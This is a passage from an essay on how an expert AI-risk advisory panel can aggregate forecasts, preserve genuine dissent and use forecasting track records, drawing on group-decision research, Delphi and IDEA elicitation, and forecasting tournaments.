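The average forecast of 0.3 misses by 0.7, so its squared error is 0.490, which equals 0.537 − 0.047. The equation always holds because each member's error is the error of the average plus the difference between her forecast and the average. Those differences add up to zero, so the cross-terms cancel when the errors are squared and averaged.

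The average forecast therefore never scores worse than the members do on average, and scores better whenever they disagree. But more disagreement doesn't necessarily make a panel more accurate. If all three members had said 0.3, the spread would have been zero and the squared error of the average would still have been 0.490. More spread helps only if the members' average squared error grows by less than the spread does, and here both grew by the same amount.

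Without Carla's forecast, the panel's average would have been 15% instead of 30%. Including her forecast improves the panel's expected score if the true probability is above 22.5%, halfway between the two averages, and worsens it if the true probability is lower. If the true probability is 25%, her forecast is the worst of the three, but including it still improves the panel's expected score.

In a large panel, a lone dissenter barely changes the average. If 59 members say 10% and one says 70%, the average is 11%. That is fine if she has made a mistake. But if she has seen a test result that the others haven't, the secretariat loses nearly all of that information by averaging, and the panel can recover it only by hearing her reasons.

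### Hidden profiles

Psychologists call a problem a *hidden profile* when a group can find the right answer only by pooling what each member alone knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the idea in 1985. In their experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the information was divided so that each member's share favoured a worse option.

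Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps groups find the answer. They asked groups of three German students to hire an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten good or bad attributes, but each student saw only six of them.

| Candidate | All the facts | What each student saw |
|---|---|---|
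| C | 7 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| A, B and D | 4 good, 6 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

All the students saw the same good attributes of A, B and D, but each saw a different pair of bad ones. For C, they all saw the same bad attributes, but each saw different good ones. In preliminary tests, 87% of students who saw all the facts chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw only one member's share.

Sealed votes did well in the earlier examples but would fail badly here. If three people each have an 11% chance of choosing C, a majority will choose C about 3% of the time. Giving extra weight to the member with the best record wouldn't help much either, because she has the same misleading share as everyone else.

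An AI panel could easily face this problem. Suppose three members are assessing a model, and all have read the developer's four reassuring test results. Each has also heard from her own contacts about two worrying results that the others don't know about. Each member weighs four reassuring results against two worrying ones and sees no need for an alert, but together they know of six worrying results.

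Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked the students for their preferences before the discussion and used the answers to form the groups. The table shows how many groups then chose C.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
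| All three had seen all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The 26% figure matters most for a panel, because every member of those groups was wrong and the disagreement still helped. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of their facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for unanimous groups. One unanimous group compared preferences and made its choice without mentioning any facts. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different candidates.

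The evidence for this effect is not very strong. The rise from 7% to 26% was only just statistically significant, and Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit. In their study, 12% of divided groups succeeded, compared with 24% of united ones. Three-quarters of the groups in which everybody was wrong were still wrong after arguing about it. The 62% may also partly reflect the students' ability, since those who preferred C despite being given a misleading share of the information may have been better judges than the rest.

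The researchers had also told every group that one candidate was clearly best and that each member knew things the others didn't, a hint that a real panel doesn't get. Even so, the groups mentioned 79% of the facts that every member had seen but just 55% of those that only one member had seen.

A published ranking would probably make hidden profiles harder to solve. If members know before they meet which answer the top-ranked colleague prefers, more of them will arrive agreeing with her, and groups that started out in agreement almost never found the right candidate.

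### Sincere objections and appointed ones

A chair who worries about too much agreement could appoint somebody to object. The Catholic Church created such a role in 1587, the "devil's advocate", who argued against each candidate for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether an appointed objector helps as much as a sincere one, and describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

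In the first, four people sat behind partitions and discussed an injury case by computer. They had to choose the victim's compensation from eight bands, and everybody started below $150,000. The messages each participant seemed to receive from the others were pre-written. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a much larger sum. Some participants believed this was her real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both cases.

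Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

In the later experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether a devil's advocate's real beliefs matter. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. The dissenter was either sincere or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view the others didn't know, one known to disagree with what she was arguing, and one known to believe it. Only the sincere dissenter led participants to think of more and better solutions. When the experimenter had asked the dissenter to argue the case, the effect disappeared, even if the others knew she believed it.

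Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a role, since they can't persuade her to change her mind. This is a concern for a ranked panel, where members know that a low-ranked colleague can gain attention by taking an extreme position. If they suspect her of doing so, they may treat a sincere objection as a performance. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

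Appointed objectors can still help. Nemeth and colleagues counted thoughts and solutions, which doesn't measure whether a group reached the right answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that devil's advocates improve group decisions. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, a later experiment, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but had more personal conflict. Real disagreement and devil's advocacy may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less prone to keep backing a losing option when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

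These findings are consistent if an appointed objector is better than none and a sincere one is better still. A chair should therefore look for members who already disagree before appointing someone who doesn't.

### Settling too early

Disagreement may also help by keeping a question open for longer. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) used a computer simulation to argue that a community of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results. As an illustration, doctors might be comparing an old drug that works for 50% of patients with a new one that works for 50.1%. They know the old drug's success rate, but think the new one's could be either 50.1% or 49.9%.

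1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better.
2. Doctors who are more than 50% sure give it to a batch of patients. The others prescribe the old drug and produce no evidence about the new one.
3. Each doctor sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, and revises her confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.
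4. They repeat this until all of them have gone back to the old drug, which ends the testing for good, or all are almost certain that the new one is better.

Suppose each batch has 1,000 patients. The new drug will help 501 of them on average, but chance typically moves that number up or down by about 16. About one batch in ten will have 480 successes or fewer. A doctor who was less than 54% sure the new drug was better would drop below 50% after seeing such a result, and would stop testing it. If every doctor was below 54% and they all see the bad batch, the whole community permanently abandons the better drug. If only two or three see it, the others keep testing, and their results can eventually persuade the doubters to try the drug again. In Zollman's simulations, communities with more contacts agreed sooner but were more often wrong.

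*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulation with other settings, at least 10,000 times each. It compared communities where everybody was in contact with everybody else to communities arranged in a ring, where each member was in contact with two neighbours. The ring did better only when there were few researchers, small batches and very little difference between the options. Otherwise the ring reached the same answer more slowly.

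The size of the difference between the drugs matters most. If the new drug worked for 55% of patients, fewer than one in a thousand batches of 1,000 patients would make it look worse than the old one, and nobody would need protection from misleading results. If it worked for 50.1% of patients, 46% of batches would make it look worse.

In Zollman's argument, the community goes wrong mainly when the options are almost equally good, so a mistake does little harm. Choosing the worse of two drugs, for example, would leave one more patient in a thousand worse off. But the stakes in AI policy may be different. If two ways of containing a model differ by 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a disaster, the difference could matter a great deal, and evidence about rare disasters is thin. Some of an AI panel's hardest questions may therefore fall within the narrow range where Zollman's result holds.

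A panel also differs from the doctors because its members mostly read evidence that other people produce. The evidence keeps coming in when members change their minds, unless the panel's agreement influences what gets tested. For example, if the EU panel concluded that a type of model was harmless, the AI Office might stop asking developers about it, and a mistaken conclusion would then be hard to discover.

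In passages from a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman says that disagreement should last long enough to stop people from discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that they never agree. Either limiting what people know or starting with people who hold extreme beliefs can achieve this. Doing both makes the disagreement too stable, and the community ends up worse off than with either alone. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2023) likewise warn that the mechanisms that keep scientists working on different approaches can do harm by delaying agreement on the best one. Slow agreement is a serious drawback for an AI panel, whose subject can change completely within a year.

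### When dissent misleads

A dissenter can make a panel's judgement worse even if she is honest and all her evidence is true. Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, model groups whose members reveal their evidence only when they disagree with the majority. In one example, five facts support the right answer and four support the wrong one. Three members know three facts each, and two of them favour the right answer. The third disagrees and reveals the two facts she knows that support the wrong answer. Each of the others now knows more facts for the wrong answer than for the right one, and changes her mind. Everyone now agrees, so the discussion ends before those two have revealed any of their facts for the right answer.

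The same thing can happen in large groups. Suppose 60 facts support the right answer and 40 the wrong one, and each member knows 39 of the 100, picked at random. Most members will start out right. But the minority will together know all 40 facts for the wrong answer, and will reveal them all. Nobody knows more than 39 facts for the right answer, so everybody who started out right switches to the wrong one.

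If each member knows 61 facts, a few will still favour the right answer after hearing the 40 against it. As they are now the dissenters, they reveal what they know, and the group learns all 60 facts for it and switches back. A panel that stopped after one round of objections would have kept the wrong answer. In real discussions people also give reasons for majority views and can reject weak evidence, so the danger is probably smaller than in the model. But a chair who asks only the dissenters to explain themselves recreates the model's conditions.

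Dissenters may also have an interest in the outcome. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and cancer look less certain than it was. The appearance of disagreement among experts was enough to delay regulation. An AI company that wanted to avoid an alert would have the same reason to keep a dispute going, and a panel that acts only when nobody objects would give the company a veto. Excluding company employees, as the EU does, reduces this risk but also excludes people who have seen unreleased models. An employee's objection may be correct even if it suits her employer, so the panel still has to look at her evidence.

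Research on companies also does not show that disagreement generally helps. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a statistical review of 78 articles, notes that four decades of research on managers who disagree about strategy had not produced consistent findings.

Reporting every objection also has a drawback. Suppose each of the EU panel's 60 members objects to one finding in 20, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects to a given finding is 0.95^60, or about 5%. If the panel wrote "some members disagreed" wherever that was true, the note would appear on about 95% of its findings, and a minister could not tell a single dissenter from an even split. The critics of the UN panel's "broad consensus" asked for competing views and the grounds for each. That would tell a minister far more, but a panel can do it only for a handful of disagreements.

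### A disagreement that survived four months of argument

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also tested whether discussion could bring experts closer to agreement. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts in four stages over four months. The organisers paid them for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

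Few participants in the tournament changed their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the final median forecasts for all risks combined, and *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results on Astral Codex Ten, gives the final medians for AI. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

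| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

According to the blog post, the two groups gave similar answers where there was plenty of past data, as on global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, and disagreed most about things that had never happened. The organisers also found little difference between the groups' forecasts of AI's scores on three benchmarks in 2030. The dispute was not only about whether AGI would arrive. When asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction caused by AI from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure.

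The format may partly explain the failure to agree. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He would rather have concentrated on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and feeling almost no connection with a dozen teammates, most of them known only by anonymous usernames. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

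McCluskey made some progress with a colleague who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect, by pointing him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Many other superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and in four months of argument he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. AI's progress in the four years since has shown that they were wrong about the hype.

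Other features of the results suggest that people's general outlook influenced their estimates more than their knowledge of AI did. Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which is hard to explain if the worried experts simply knew something about AI that the others didn't. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where these risks are a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, though neither this nor the pattern in the estimates shows which group was right.

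The disagreement was useful to officials even though it changed few participants' minds. If the organisers had published only 1.7%, the midpoint of the two groups' medians for extinction caused by AI, they would have hidden that one group put the risk at about 1 in 260 and the other at about 1 in 30. They would also have hidden that the groups largely agreed about the next few years of AI benchmarks but disagreed about what powerful AI would do to the world. That second point shows governments which question needs more research.

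The exact size of the gap is less reliable. When the organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their answers were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, but nobody had checked how much the wording affected their answers.

### Evidence, models and values

A panel can't give every objection as much attention as the tournament's organisers gave theirs, so it needs a quick way to sort them, such as checking whether the dissenter has different evidence, a different model of how the world works, or different values.

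To check for different evidence, the chair can ask the dissenter what she knows that her colleagues don't, then ask everybody for a new forecast. If the forecasts move towards hers, the panel has found a piece of a hidden profile. Her rank shouldn't matter, because the lowest-ranked member may be the only one who has seen the test. She may be unable to share what she knows, for example if she recently left a developer and signed a confidentiality agreement. Even then she could suggest what to ask for, and the EU panel can ask the Commission to request it if 20 members agree.

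If everybody has the same evidence and they still disagree, the dissenter probably has a different model. The chair can ask what she expects to see in the next year or two that her colleagues don't. Her record is relevant if it covers similar questions, and the new predictions will add to it. The panel can also ask everybody to make the same assumption and forecast again. The tournament's organisers did this with AGI and found that most of the gap had other causes. When the competing models lead to the same predictions for years, as they largely did in the tournament, the panel can't settle the matter and should give officials both figures with the reasons for each.

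Panel members who agree on every probability can still disagree about what to do because they have different values. Suppose two members both see a 5% chance that a model will cause serious harm. One thinks missing a real danger would be 30 times as bad as raising a false alarm, so she should want an alert whenever the chance is above about 3%. The other thinks it would be 10 times as bad, which puts his threshold at about 9%. More evidence will lead them to agree only if it moves the probability outside that range, and their forecasting records can't show which of them is right. The officials who are accountable for the result should choose between the two thresholds.

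Some members will object even though they have no new evidence, expect the same events as everyone else and weigh the harms in the same way. They may be mistaken, or their employer may prefer a delay. The panel can reasonably leave such objections out of its summary, but it should be slow to decide that an objection is of this kind. Experienced people sometimes notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is, and a member who has just been asked to justify herself in front of higher-ranked colleagues may be unable to explain her concern.

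## Procedures that use track records and keep dissent

A visible ranking gives panel members several reasons to keep quiet, and a panel can't weigh objections that nobody voices. But a panel can get some of the benefit of track records without showing members a ranking. Several procedures do this by controlling what members know about each other and when they learn it, and a panel can combine most of them.

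### Sealed first estimates

Before any discussion, the secretariat can send every member the same question and the same evidence, and ask each for a probability, a range and a few lines of reasons. Members don't see each other's answers, so they can't follow an earlier speaker or a famous colleague. On the earnings website Estimize, the average forecast was usually more accurate when people forecast without seeing others' forecasts.

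Sealed estimates would also remove a weakness of the silence procedure, which treats a member's silence as agreement. If the secretariat asks for numbers, silence counts as a missing response, and the chair can see, for example, that only 22 of 60 members gave an estimate.

Sealed answers take little effort to collect, but they are not enough. When each member holds a different piece of the evidence, as in the experiment on hiring a pilot, the sealed answers will mostly be wrong together, and only discussion can help. People also misread questions. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a 2025 workshop on AI and malware whose organisers had to discard two experts' answers after learning that both had misunderstood what they were estimating. A secretariat should therefore ask members to put the question in their own words before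 asking them for a number.

### Anonymous rounds

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) sums up its principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. After a sealed first round, members see how everybody answered, and usually why, but not who gave each answer. They can then revise their answers, and the organisers repeat this a fixed number of times or until the answers stop changing. Because the answers are anonymous, members can't defer to particular colleagues, and they can change their minds without embarrassment.

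But members can still follow the majority. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) had 52 students answer five multiple-choice questions ten times each. Between rounds, the students saw how some of the others had answered, without names or reasons. They earned 10 tokens for a right answer, 6 for "I am not sure" and nothing for a wrong one, so choosing an answer earned more on average only if they were more than 60% confident in it.

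The students influenced each other substantially, even though they exchanged so little information. About 90% of those who started with the right answer still had it in later rounds. About half of those who started out unsure ended up right, compared with about a quarter of those who started out wrong. The groups did worst on "tricky" questions, where an answer that seems obviously correct is wrong. Many students were confidently wrong on these at the start, and seeing each other's answers made things worse.

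Many questions about AI may be tricky in this sense. In 2022, for example, many forecasters thought it obvious that language models would not win a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad within three years. But the students saw only counts of answers, so a student who had worked out a logic puzzle couldn't show the others her proof. A Delphi exercise that circulates written reasons should do better, though Girard and colleagues didn't test one.

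Their payment scheme also suggests that panels could improve by letting members say they are unsure. Most of the learning came from students who had been willing to do so. If members have that option, readers of the results can tell whether 30 people agree because they know something or because the secretariat required an answer.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent Delphi study of AI risk, did both. In it, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Between rounds they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments explaining them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, the chair and vice-chair of the EU panel, are among the study's many authors,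 most of whom contributed as participants or reviewers. So the people who would have to introduce such a procedure on the panel already know how one works.

Delphi's main drawback is the time it takes. The three rounds took three months, and 58 of the 272 experts did not finish all of them. An EU panel that suspected a model was dangerous could not wait that long.

### Talking, then estimating again

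The IDEA protocol keeps the sealed estimates but adds a conversation. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how researchers use it for AI:

1. Each expert studies the evidence alone and gives a first estimate with written reasons.
2. The organisers collect the estimates and hold a discussion that concentrates on where the experts disagree.
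3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates.

Experts don't have to agree at the end, or even change their first estimate. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. They choose the range before stating their confidence in it, which is meant to reduce overconfidence.

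Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the protocol to estimate how much AI helps criminals attack companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The experts estimated, for example, how likely an attacker would be to get through each stage of an attack with an AI that could solve a particular hacking puzzle. Superforecasters ran the discussion between the two rounds of estimates. This role suits people with a proven record, because they can ask for reasons and base rates without swaying the experts with their own estimates.

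Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as people should if they have the same information as everyone else. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another. Officials should be careful with this measure, because an expert who knows something the others don't can reasonably be both far from the average and confident.

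Under the protocol, each expert faced about 50 estimates per round, covering ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability, with a range and reasons for each estimate. The work took weeks or months. The malware workshop gave experts only 15 minutes per question, including five for discussion, and its organisers concluded that this was too short.

The Sheffield method, which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield, also starts with private judgements and moves on to discussion. The experts see each other's answers with names attached, and a trained facilitator then helps them agree on one probability distribution. She asks them what a rational and impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion would now believe, rather than asking them to compromise, so an expert can accept a result that differs from her own view.

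A single agreed distribution is easy for an official to use. But it doesn't show the individual judgements, and a senior member who argues well can influence it more than his evidence justifies. A panel that chose this method would have to publish the private judgements alongside the agreed distribution.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that bears on the choice between the two methods. A live audience of 5,180 people answered questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Groups of five then had one minute to agree on an answer to four of the questions, after which everyone privately answered again. The agreed answers were more accurate than any of seven formulas for combining the group's first answers, including the median and a rule that favours people who resist influence, which supports Sheffield's use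 of an agreed answer. But the average of people's private second answers was even more accurate, which supports IDEA, although this result varied with the question.

### Separate small groups

In Navajas and colleagues' best-known finding, groups discussed questions separately, and the average of just four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Discussion mattered, since people who answered a question a second time without discussing it improved by less than 3%. Keeping the groups separate also mattered. Discussion made members of a group more alike but made the groups more different from each other, so their errors partly cancelled out. The average of five people's second answers, given after discussion in five different groups, was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers.

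This lets a panel hold a discussion while limiting the influence of any one persuasive or highly ranked member to her own group.

The malware workshop is an example of this with AI experts. Its organisers split the participants into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation, and asked how likely criminals would be to build working malware with an AI's help. The groups gave clearly different answers. Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve hard hacking puzzles would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that solving tidy puzzles proves little about real malware work, which is messier. If all the experts had sat together, one of these arguments might have won before they had properly considered the other.

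The gap may also be partly due to chance in who spoke up in each group, because only seven people answered every question. Either way, the organisers learned which issue the estimates depended on, and they recommended more direct tests of whether AI helps people do the real task.

This procedure needs a panel with enough people who know the subject. Also, if members of two different groups each hold half of the evidence, neither group will put the halves together. The secretariat can solve that by circulating each group's reasons to the others afterwards and asking for one more private estimate. The gain would also be smaller than in Navajas and colleagues' auditorium, where the audience guessed at facts. Members of an AI panel read the same reports, so their groups will often be wrong in the same direction.

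### Scores that only the secretariat sees

A panel can use its members' track records without showing them to the panel. The secretariat scores members' forecasts or their answers to test questions, as in Cooke's model, and applies the resulting weights only after members have given their final estimates, so they cannot copy a known leader or compete for first place. The secretariat could still tell each member her own score, which helped the groups in the scatter-plot experiments.

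Few studies of AI risk have tried this. The closest example is *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. They surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks needed to rebuild a virus. Some had AI systems from mid-2025 and some had only the internet. The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

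The researchers then picked the 15 respondents who had been most accurate on 12 questions with known answers, and reported their views separately. All respondents together put the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, while the most accurate 15 put it at 0.18%. A panel's weighted and unweighted figures might differ in the same way.

The 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Virologists had done worst at predicting the trial, so none of them made the list, and a panel that reported only the weighted figure would have left out their whole discipline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that estimates of biological risk need people who understand weapons or work on defences as well as biosecurity specialists. A secretariat should therefore report any weighted figure alongside the unweighted one. Twelve questions are also very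 few, and most of the evidence came from a single trial.

Having the secretariat hold members' scores would cause a problem at the EU panel. Under the European Commission's regulation, the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run the panel's secretariat together. The AI Office also receives the panel's alerts, and the Commission decides who gets another term. Members who knew that these officials held their scores would have much the same worries as members of a ranked panel. The Joint Research Centre alone or a university could hold the scores instead.

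### Scores by topic, and rewards for helping the group

Officials and the public could also see how well the panel as a whole forecasts on each subject. A yearly table might show that its forecasts about cyberattacks had been well calibrated, while its forecasts about biology had been too high. The table would not single out any member as long as enough people had answered each set of questions. If only three members forecast on biology, the panel's biology score is close to a score for each of them.

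The topics need to be narrow, as two studies of AI and biology show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Respondents to Parry and colleagues' survey, by contrast, greatly overestimated what beginners would achieve with AI in a laboratory. A single score for "AI and biology" would average these opposite errors and make experts' judgment look better than it was on either question.

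Panels can also change what they reward, for example by using Budescu and Chen's scores, which measure how much each member improves the group's forecast. When Anna, Ben and Carla gave chances of 10%, 20% and 60% to an incident that later happened, their average of 30% had a squared error of 0.49. Without Carla the error would have been 0.72, so her score is +0.23. Without Anna it would have been 0.36, so her score is −0.13. This gives Carla a reason to speak up even when no one agrees with her.

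Paying people for their contribution can, however, reward exaggeration. Suppose Carla believes 60% and knows what Anna and Ben have said. If she says 60%, the panel's average will be 30%, which she thinks is much too low. If she says 100%, the average rises to 43%, and the panel's expected squared error, given her belief, falls from 0.33 to 0.27. Contribution scores therefore work best when members give sealed estimates and the secretariat uses the scores as weights instead of prizes. Another option is to pay for reasons that improve other people's forecasts, as the 2022 tournament did.

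### Signed minority reports

Private estimates show officials how far members disagree, but a member who feels strongly also needs a way to say so in public, such as a minority report. Members who disagree with the panel's text see the final draft and get a few days to write and sign a statement of their reasons, which the panel must publish with the main text. This makes presenting a united front less tempting, because the chair no longer has to choose between blocking a report and hiding a disagreement.

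The EU already has such a rule for its food safety scientists. Its 2002 food law requires the European Food Safety Authority to record minority opinions and publish them with the majority's. In 2009, two of the authority's expert panels judged that antibiotic-resistance genes in genetically modified plants were unlikely to cause harm. Two members disagreed, and the authority published their opinions alongside the joint report. The AI panel could add the same requirement to its rules of procedure.

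Central banks offer a more demanding model. Members of the board of Sweden's Riksbank can enter a formal reservation against a decision on interest rates. Between 2010 and 2013 the deputy governor Lars Svensson did so repeatedly, arguing that rates were too high and setting out the path of future rates he would have chosen instead. Inflation then stayed below the bank's target, and in 2015 the bank cut its main rate below zero. The numbers Svensson gave at the time make it possible for economists to argue, as they still do, about how far the majority was to blame.

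An AI panel should likewise ask dissenters to state what they expect to happen by a given date, such as next summer, because an objection like "the risks are understated" can never be shown to be wrong. This requirement would also discourage people who object out of habit or to please an employer, since predictions are much harder to make than vague objections.

Members with the least secure jobs may have the most to lose from signing a public dissent. They should be able to send an unsigned objection through the secretariat, though officials might reasonably give it less attention. The EU panel's members also sign confidentiality declarations, so a dissenter who relies on a developer's secret test results would need to write a full dissent for the AI Office and a shorter one for the public.

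### How studies of AI risk have combined their experts

Estimates of cyber risk can draw on decades of records of software flaws and break-ins, but biological attacks have been so rare that researchers rely mainly on expert judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore strongly emphasizes calibration training and drawing out disagreements in an orderly way. The table shows what the recent studies did.

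| Study | Who answered | Weights | How it reported disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* | 7 cybersecurity experts | Equal | Confidence intervals, and each group's average |
| Murray and colleagues | 9 cybersecurity experts | Equal | Middle half of the simulated losses |
| Forecasting Research Institute on biology | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | Equal (medians) | Confidence interval for the median |
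| Parry and colleagues | 77 superforecasters and experts | Equal (medians), plus a median for the 15 most accurate | Middle half of the estimates |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI risk experts | Equal (means) | Confidence interval for the mean |

None of them used track records, except in Parry and colleagues' extra figure. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts are risk specialists without proven forecasting records, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

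The last column matters because a confidence interval for a mean or median measures how much the result might have changed if the researchers had asked different experts, not how much the experts disagree. It shrinks as more people are asked, however much they disagree. Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 21.5% on average, with an interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. Between 34 and 163 people answered, so an interval that wide implies that individual answers typically lay somewhere between 14 and 31 points from the average. A minister who saw only the interval could easily conclude, wrongly, that experts broadly agree on about one in five. Saeri and colleagues also note that their experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophes were.

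Reporting the middle half of the estimates shows disagreement that the median alone leaves out. Parry and colleagues' respondents gave a median estimate of 0.3% for a major outbreak, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

Murray and colleagues found a good way to keep extreme views in a combined estimate. They repeatedly picked one of the nine experts at random, drew all the numbers for a simulated year from that person's ranges, and pooled the results, rather than averaging the experts' numbers at each step. A worried expert's full set of estimates therefore made up a ninth of the total. For ransomware, the average loss was above the middle half of the simulated losses, because a minority of very bad outcomes pulled it up. An official who saw only the average would have overestimated losses in a typical year, while the middle half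 alone would have left out the very bad outcomes.

They also tried replacing human experts with an AI system that played five specialists. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated specialists also disagreed with each other less than real ones did. AI systems have improved a great deal since, but a secretariat that filled empty seats this way should check that it isn't also removing dissent.

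The studies also show why it helps to ask what would happen under stated conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the laboratory test. AI had already matched them, so the higher figure seemed to apply at once. Yet when Parry and colleagues later asked different people a similar question, the median was still 0.3%. The new respondents may have doubted that the test meant much, or people may respond less to real news than they expect to. Either way, when a condition comes true, a panel should ask its members again instead of inferring their current views from their earlier forecasts.

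### Secrecy and public accountability

Hidden scores and anonymous estimates prevent citizens and developers from seeing who gave the advice and how often that person has been wrong. They have good reason to ask, because public money pays for these panels and the advice can lead to action against named companies. The critics of the UN panel complained that outsiders couldn't see how it reached its conclusions, and a secret weighting formula would make that worse.

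A panel can disclose nearly everything except who gave which estimate. It can publish its weighting rule before anyone gives an estimate, and afterward publish every estimate without names, along with the reasons, the vote count and the signed minority reports. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic and would learn far more than they do now.

The secretariat can publish the scores later, but it should wait until each member has left the panel. Publication would deter officials from tampering with weights and let historians and future governments see who was right. Members of the EU panel can serve again after two years, so if the scores came out at the end of the first term, returning members would start their second with their rankings public. The secretariat should give each score a range that shows how much of it could be luck.

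Delaying the release of scores doesn't remove every distortion. New Federal Reserve members became more cautious in debate even though the transcripts were published five years later. But those members knew that economists would read their exact words, and a calibration score on a few dozen questions, released after someone has gone back to her university, seems less frightening. Delay also reduces accountability, because a government could reappoint a poor forecaster and the public wouldn't find out for years. An outside auditor with access to the scores could at least warn the Commission about members whose estimates are consistently useless.

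### One qualified alert from start to finish

The EU panel could adopt most of these procedures without a change in the law. The European Commission's regulation lets the panel add more specific steps for qualified alerts to its own rules. The regulation sets only a minimum for what an alert must contain, so the panel can attach any figures it likes. European Commission staff reported that the panel was still discussing the scope of its initial work on cyber risk, loss of control and other subjects at its first in-person meeting, on 23 November.

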